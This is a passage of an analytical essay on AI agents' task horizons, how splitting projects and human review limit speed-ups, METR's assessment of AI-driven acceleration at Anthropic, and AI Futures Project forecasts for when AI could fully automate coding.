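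Naam compares these lengths with the horizons he would expect on METR's tasks. He predicts those from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, using the rule of thumb that every five points double the 80% horizon. The predicted horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times his figures for the two companies. Naam accepts that steady exponential growth would soon close even a hundredfold gap. His more important claim is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend, so the gap is widening.

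That conclusion may depend on his choice of 80%. We can fit METR's curve to OpenAI's two published rates for each month, treating the tasks in each band as if they all took 2.8 or 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints):

| Horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, compared with about every three and a half months on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon hardly changed.

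The 80% values are sensitive to small changes in the rates, because they extrapolate to tasks about ten times shorter than those used to measure the rates. If October's rate on the longer tasks had been 38% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be under 7 minutes, and at 32% it would be 28 minutes. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly a coincidence, since this calculation leaves out his adjustment.

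Still, no plausible adjustment for bad requests would raise October's 80% horizon to nine hours. If a tenth of the requests were impossible, removing them would lengthen the horizon to only 26 minutes.

For splitting up a project, a low 80% horizon does the most damage where nobody can check the pieces and retry the failures.

### Whose minutes, and which tasks

Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, but says his gaps are larger than that. Even so, a factor of ten would remove most of them. The 5-to-18-fold difference between METR's contractors and maintainers would shrink the 33-fold gap to between about twofold and sevenfold. This adjustment applies only if OpenAI's estimated hours are for a researcher who already knows the code, and the whole gap remains if they are for a newcomer.

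The tasks aren't a random sample either, and this matters most for short ones. A researcher who can fix something in nine minutes will often just do it, because explaining the job to an agent and reading the answer could take as long. Naam's 80% horizons therefore depend on nine-minute tasks that may be unusual. Some will be unclear or unpleasant, and others so routine that nobody bothers to describe them properly.

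OpenAI's headline rates also count a task as a success only if nobody intervened. That standard is strict, since an agent that needs one two-minute correction during a six-hour task has hardly failed. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, so including them more than doubles the success rate. If that were still true in October, the 35% unaided rate would correspond to at least 70% with help. This is only an illustration, because the two reports used different methods and interventions have probably become rarer.

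Even so, some of the gap is probably real. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of ways its original tasks differ from real ones. A program can score all of the original tasks, none involves other agents, and few limit resources or penalize mistakes. At an AI company, a careless agent can waste an expensive training run or break a system that colleagues are using.

Naam credits METR with working to improve its benchmarks and mentions a new report, apparently the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. The report covers publicly available models and work relevant to AI research, and according to its title, their capabilities are "getting harder to measure". In METR's failed trial of model-designed evaluations, the people who would have used the work judged it, so the trial resembles OpenAI's data more than METR's older tasks do. The result fits Naam's view that agents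 do worse when their work has to be useful to somebody.

### What people do between the pieces

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes OpenAI's researchers deciding what needs doing while several agents take on bounded pieces of the work. In mid-August, the research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human work. By October, each researcher used 5.7 such days per calendar day, and two thirds had at least four agents running at once at peak times, according to Infobae. These figures don't measure how much human work the agents replaced.

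The September report divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running experiments, analysing the results and communicating them. Between January and August, researchers increased their use of agents in every phase, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of what the agents wrote. People also supplied most of the main ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea in their part of GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex. One said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

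*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes an experiment in which nobody stepped in between the pieces of a project. Agents received the main research questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and clearly rejected both.

The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day. AI review tools flagged many of the faults that the experts later found, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. A supervisor who checked in once a day might have told them to find better data and try again. However, two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that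 an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach.

The person managing the shop project between tasks would make the same kind of judgement. If three refund tasks in a row went wrong, they would have to decide whether to try again, describe the task better or change how the shop stores payments.

### When review becomes the limit

A simple model shows how an agent can fail more than half the time and still save a lot of work. Let *w* be the time a person spends describing a piece, *v* the time spent reviewing the result, *p* the agent's chance of success without help, and *f* the extra time needed to rescue a failed piece. The average human time per piece is

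$$w+v+(1-p)f$$

Suppose a piece of a project would take a person three hours to do alone. Describing it takes 10 minutes, reviewing the result takes 20, and fixing a failed attempt takes an hour.

| Success without help | Human time per piece | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 1 hour 16 minutes | 2.4 times |
| 46% | 1 hour 2 minutes | 2.9 times |
| 90% | 36 minutes | 5 times |
| 100% | 30 minutes | 6 times |

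At OpenAI's October rate, the shop's engineer would step in on 30 of the 56 pieces and still finish after about 58 hours of work instead of 167. This assumes that the engineer does other useful work while the agents are working.

Doubling the agents' success rate from 23% to 46% also makes the engineer only about a fifth faster. Even with perfect agents, the engineer would be at most six times as fast, because they would still have to describe and review every piece. To go faster than that, people would have to spend less time on each piece or let agents do the reviewing.

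Twenty minutes of review may be too little. TechRadar reports that work that seems finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting, and Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop" that needs a close look before anyone builds on it. If review took an hour and a half, the speed-up at a 46% success rate would fall from 2.9 to less than 1.4. Running more agents leaves people with less attention for each one. By mid-October, more than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers ran at least sixteen agents at once. Someone who ran sixteen agents all day would have half an hour for each, with no time left for anything else.

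Studies of programmers suggest the amount of code to review is rising quickly. A July 2026 study of 802 developers (He et al.) found pull requests at 2.09 times the baseline. If each pull request still took as long to review, a team that used to spend 8 hours a week on reviews would now need nearly 17. Faster or more superficial reviews would save that time but let more faults through.

Much of the extra code also seems not to reach users quickly. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. This is about what we would expect if coding made up 36% of the work behind a release and everything else took as long as before:

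$$\frac{1}{0.64+0.36/2.8}\approx 1.3$$

The other 64% would include not only review but also testing, agreeing on what to build and fixing what users report. Alternatively, developers may be putting more changes into each release, or agents may be writing a lot of code that adds little. In either case, the number of pieces that agents complete is a poor guide to how quickly whole projects get done.

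### Twice the pace at Anthropic

The best outside evidence of large gains comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed around 15 key employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

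Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.) Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

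Anthropic's staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people, not from agents working by themselves. This fits Anthropic's measurements from August, when its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research. Infobae explains that Claude leads a task if it can do most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran without people. The investigation is therefore good evidence that agents speed up projects that people coordinate, but much weaker evidence of what an AI orchestrator could do.

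Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. But he defended the decision and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

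METR's figure of about two is also far below what some Anthropic employees report. Those using the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These answers came from informal polls and interviews, and people may overestimate how much faster they work. But both figures could be right. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go only about twice as fast.

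A survey at OpenAI suggests a gain of similar size. Researchers were asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If output is proportional to headcount, a team that would accept this trade gets about 1.7 times as much done with agents as without them. The question was hypothetical, and three months is too short for a team to feel the full loss of its colleagues. As more work is automated, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and increasingly slow progress.

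## How much horizon full automation needs, and how that moves forecasts

A forecast based on horizons needs three numbers: the horizon agents have now, the horizon they would need, and the time each doubling takes. If the doubling time stays constant,

$$\text{date}=\text{start}+\text{doubling time}\times\log_2\frac{\text{required horizon}}{\text{present horizon}}$$

Splitting a project mainly affects the horizon an agent needs. An agent that builds the whole online shop alone needs a horizon of about a month, but one that works under a good orchestrator may need only a few days.

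### From a horizon to a date

Suppose agents had a 50% horizon of 16 hours in March 2026. An 80-hour horizon is five times as long, or 2.3 doublings, which would take just over nine months at four months per doubling. The table also shows the dates if each doubling takes seven months, roughly METR's trend for 2019 to 2025.

| Required 50% horizon | Doublings | Date with four-month doublings | Date with seven-month doublings |
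|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 2.3 | turn of 2026–27 | July 2027 |
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | May 2027 | early 2028 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | July 2028 | spring 2030 |

These dates are only illustrations, because the starting value is unreliable. METR gave "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which was at the limit of what its old task suite could measure. If the true value was 32 hours, every date comes one doubling time earlier. The four-month line roughly matches one other estimate. It predicts 45 hours for September, when GPT-6 Astra came out, and Faisal's article puts recent models at about one working week, though the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

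The required success rate matters as much as the required length. METR's 80% horizon for the same Mythos model was 3 hours 6 minutes. A work-month is 5.8 doublings from that horizon, instead of 3.4, so if the horizon doubles every four months, agents would reach month-long tasks in February 2028 instead of May 2027.

### The horizon an automated coder needs

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has published the most detailed estimates of the horizon that full automation of coding would need. Its *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when an AI could do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland's median for the required horizon was ten work-years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. Nikola Jurkovic's median was a month and a half. At the 4.5-month doubling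 time they both used, the difference between their medians alone shifts the forecast date by more than two years.

Lifland thought a horizon of six months would be enough if it were measured on real work and timed by the best people. He raised this to ten years because he was extrapolating from METR's tasks, which are tidier than real work, and from METR's human times. The ten-year figure is therefore partly a correction for the gap between benchmarks and real work.

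Lifland and Jurkovic set the success rate at 80% because AI skills are uneven. A team of people that fails a task in the allotted time can usually finish it with more time, but they thought a 2025 AI that completed 40% of tasks in the time people take would complete only 45 to 50% with ten times as long. They considered requiring 90% or more, but expected an AI this capable to be better at planning and correcting its mistakes.

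They also tried a second method, which estimates some difficulties separately from the horizon. It starts when AIs roughly match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that people worked on for up to eight hours. The first step is to reach month-long tasks that have clear instructions and tests and involve changing up to 10,000 lines of code. Lifland's median estimate for this step was 18 months of progress at the 2024 pace. They then estimated how many more months AIs would need for each further difficulty. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

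| Further difficulty | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files totalling up to 500,000 lines | 3 months | 3 months | 11 months |
| No tests supplied, only a vague description | 6 months | 3 months | 18 months |
| Several projects that have to work together | 1.4 months | 1.2 months | 2 months |

All of them thought that making projects work together would add little, because an AI that could handle huge codebases would already have most of the skills. The gap is larger for vague descriptions. FutureSearch's forecasters expected AIs to need memory to weigh the changing wishes of many people, and an AI working for the shop's owner would face the same problem with just one person.

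AI Futures Project's next model, introduced in *AI Futures Model* (2025), forecasts when an AI company will have an "automated coder". A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model projects the horizon using effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, rather than calendar date. The forecasters choose the horizon they think an automated coder needs, and the model calculates how much effective compute would produce that horizon and when a company would have that much.

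In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives only the "impressiveness of Opus 4.6" as a reason. It doesn't mention decomposition, so the cut doesn't support the bundle view. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland described splitting up a problem as one of the skills that AIs still had to learn for long tasks. On that view, the ability to split up problems is part of having a long horizon and doesn't replace it.

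Requiring a horizon of three years instead of one adds 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo adopted in the same update. He had previously assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months. His median date for the automated coder moved about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, so most of the change must have come from other factors.

Even his new requirement is far above Cotra's. She suggested that agents that consistently do 80-hour tasks might make continuous progress on projects of any size. Suppose "consistently" means an 80% success rate, and the task length agents can handle at that rate doubles every four months from 3 hours 6 minutes in March 2026. It would then reach 80 hours in October 2027 and a work-year in April 2029. Perfect splitting would bring the date forward by about 19 months, or 33 months if each doubling takes seven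 months. The real gain would be smaller, because this estimate assumes that 80-hour agents can also do all the coordination.

The starting 80% horizon is disputed. A reader of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* on LessWrong assumed that the horizon doubles every 125 days, or about four months, and calculated that agents would reach a one-month 80% horizon in February 2029. That is a year later than the date calculated from the Mythos figure. The reader used a different fit to METR's data, which implies a starting 80% horizon of well under an hour.

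### If each doubling takes less time than the last

Kokotajlo's mid-2028 median is earlier than April 2029 partly because his model lets horizons grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling easier than the one before. Forecasters give two main reasons to expect such growth.

One reason horizons could grow faster is that agents are getting better at recovering from their errors. Suppose an agent repairs 90% of its serious mistakes, and the remaining 10% give it a 16-hour half-life. If it repaired 92%, its half-life would be 20 hours. At 94% it would be 27 hours, at 96% it would be 40, and at 98% it would be 80. An agent that repaired every mistake would have no limit. Equal improvements in the repair rate would therefore add more and more hours to the half-life.

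But the last few mistakes may be the hardest to catch. If each year's progress only halved the share of mistakes that went uncaught, the horizon would double every year and growth would stay exponential. Some mistakes, such as a data model that can't represent gift cards, also don't show up until much later.

Lifland also argues that horizons must eventually become infinite, because he expects AIs to outperform the best people on tasks of every length. He thinks that going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many new skills, while going from 100-year to 500-year tasks requires few. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that horizon growth will speed up between a day and a month, the range that matters for the shop.

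The other reason is divisibility, the basis of Cunningham's conjecture about team time. Better error recovery should help with any long task, but divisibility should speed up progress only on work that can be split. If divisibility is the main cause, horizons could rise sharply for rebuilding programs and hardly change for a long debugging job.

To see how much this matters, let the first doubling take *d* months and each later one take a fraction *q* of the time before it. Then *n* doublings take

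$$d\,\frac{1-q^{\,n}}{1-q}$$

As *n* grows, the total approaches *d*/(1 − *q*), so the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. With the same 16-hour start in March 2026 and a first doubling of four months, the formula gives these dates for the 50% horizon:

| Each doubling takes | One work-month | One work-year | Ten work-years | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same time | May 2027 | July 2028 | August 2029 | never |
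| 5% less than the last | April 2027 | March 2028 | December 2028 | November 2032 |
| 10% less | March 2027 | December 2027 | May 2028 | July 2029 |
| 20% less | February 2027 | July 2027 | September 2027 | November 2027 |

The dispute over splitting matters less if the time horizon doubles faster and faster. With a constant doubling time, going from a work-month to ten work-years takes 28 months. If each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, it takes only seven months, so forecasts would depend little on which of those two horizons a large project needs.

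Nobody knows which row is right. Lifland and Jurkovic used 10% in 2025 for the cases where growth sped up, which Lifland now says seemed "roughly reasonable". For the newer model, he estimated how much harder various jumps in task length were, then chose a value that roughly matched those estimates, while also giving some weight to fitting past data. In 2025 he put 45% on exponential growth and 45% on faster-than-exponential growth. He now puts about 90% on faster-than-exponential growth.

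His theory predicts that as agents improve at long tasks, their success rate will fall less steeply with task length. He said in the interview that this didn't seem to be happening yet.

Kwa warned in his January note for METR that this parameter can move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for setting it. The effect is large because a required horizon of many years is many doublings away, and small changes in the time each one takes add up. Doublings might also take longer in the 2030s, because spending on chips and researchers can't keep rising at its present rate for long.

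### Forecasts that don't need a required horizon

The project changed its approach in August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. The project's main method now uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. The method extrapolates uplift minus one, which is zero when AI doesn't help.

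Kokotajlo estimated that present uplift is 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Requiring an uplift of 40 would delay that date by only about five months. The estimate of present uplift matters more. He gives 1.04 as something like a lower bound, based on a METR study whose results METR considered too low. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030.

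Forecasts based on uplift can be made without estimating how far projects can be split, because engineers who use agents already split the work wherever it helps. But those engineers also coordinate the work, so extending the trend to an uplift of 20 assumes that AI will take over coordination too, and at the same pace.

A third method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, and all three methods give similar dates. This agreement, which Kokotajlo finds encouraging, is weaker evidence than it seems because the same few people chose the inputs, and they accept that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Their forecasts also assume that AI companies advance as fast as technically possible, without government limits or other deliberate slowdowns. By 24 November, the AI Futures Project had not published a newer update to its timelines.

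Kwa has built a simpler model without horizons, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has eight parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33, and it assumes that AI never automates the last fraction of the work. If AI automates a share *f* of the tasks and does them much faster than people, the speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

Kwa's median date for 99% automation of AI research and development is 2032. He doesn't put much weight on the exact year, because he spent only about 15 hours on the model and its inputs are educated guesses.

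### Two forecasts for the end of 2026

In January, Cotra's median forecast for the 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave about a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Seven weeks later, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she now expected a horizon of more than 100 hours on the kind of software tasks in METR's suite.

The January forecast was clearly too low if recent models can do a week's work. The revised one may be slightly too high, since a 40-hour horizon in September that doubled every 3.6 months would reach 100 hours around the end of January 2027. But the 40-hour figure is so uncertain that a miss of a few weeks would not be meaningful. Cotra had also predicted that METR would struggle to build tasks long enough to measure such agents, but METR built a new suite.

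Her forecast for full automation changed much less. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of the year. Other forecasters told her this seemed high, but after raising her horizon forecast fourfold, she again thought 10% was about right. She saw research judgement and creativity as separate obstacles that longer horizons wouldn't necessarily remove.

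In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt made a bolder forecast, but only for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He expected the 50% horizon on these tasks to reach years or even decades by the end of 2026, and the 90% horizon to be only hours or days.

The two halves of this forecast are compatible if success falls very slowly as projects get longer. Suppose the 50% horizon is five work-years and the 90% horizon is one eight-hour day. On METR's curve, agents would then complete about 78% of month-long projects. A customer who could accept a failure rate of about 22% could hand over the whole project, but one who needed 90% reliability would still have to split it into day-long tasks and check each one.

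There isn't enough evidence to say whether he was right. Agents have done years of work on some programs, such as Bun, but with a person watching. Epoch AI still didn't consider MirrorCode fully solved in September, which counts against horizons of decades, although MirrorCode's pass mark is stricter than Greenblatt's.

His horizon estimate for easily checked tasks had grown about fivefold relative to METR's figure, but he too raised his forecast for full automation by less. His probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 rose only from about 15% to just under 30%, because much of that research is expensive to check or takes judgement.

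### If people keep the architecture

Both forecasts allow for an intermediate outcome in which agents soon do nearly all the easily divided work, while people still handle architecture and integration. For the shop, an engineer would choose the data model and decide when to reserve stock. Agents would write almost all the code, and the engineer would resolve conflicts between their pieces.

Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* gives a reason to expect this. A list of the tasks in a job leaves out high-level skills that people use throughout the day, because those skills never appear on a to-do list. An agent could therefore complete every item on the shop's list and still be unable to run the project.

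Under Kwa's formula, if people keep a fifth of the work, the project goes at most five times faster, however good the agents are at the rest. Kokotajlo's 20-fold uplift would require people's share to fall to 5%. A company could therefore have agents that write almost all its code and still be well short of an automated coder.

How long this stage lasts depends on how quickly agents learn to design. Cotra suggested that dividing a six-month project properly might take two months, or 334 hours. Agents' horizon would grow from 16 hours in March 2026 to 334 hours around the end of August 2027 if it doubled every four months. Greenblatt thinks that judgement improves much more slowly than general ability. If the horizon for design work doubled every ten months instead, it would not reach 334 hours until November 2029. In the two years between those dates, agents could finish many months of well-divided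 work but would still need a person to divide it.

### One kind of software at a time

Agents' horizons now differ so much between kinds of work that a single date for the automation of software would be misleading. The next table shows when agents would reach a 50% horizon of one work-month on three kinds of task. Projections for METR's tasks assume a four-month doubling time. Those for OpenAI's research tasks use the five-month doubling time and starting value from the rough fit to OpenAI's published success rates.

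| Kind of work | 50% horizon in 2026 | One work-month |
|---|---|---|
| Easily checked software that needs few new ideas | one month to several years (Greenblatt, March) | already reached |
| METR's newer tasks | about 40 hours (September) | May 2027 |
| Research tasks inside OpenAI | 2 hours 13 minutes (October) | May 2029 |

The formula is right, but it can mislead when someone applies it to one kind of work and uses the result to forecast another. Someone who had seen only the C compiler and the translation of Bun might conclude that agents can already build the shop without help. OpenAI's figures alone might lead someone to expect month-long projects to be out of reach until 2029, although agents translated all of Bun in May 2026.

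At an 80% success rate, the formula gives no useful date for OpenAI's tasks, because the 80% horizon on them hardly changed between March and October. Extrapolating the small rise would give a doubling time of nearly two years and a work-month horizon in the 2040s.

The shop doesn't fit any of the three rows. Its code resembles the easily checked software, and agents can test much of it by placing orders and issuing refunds. The decisions about stock, prices and payments are more like the research tasks, because only the owner can say whether they are right. A forecast for the shop needs one date for the code and a later one for those decisions.
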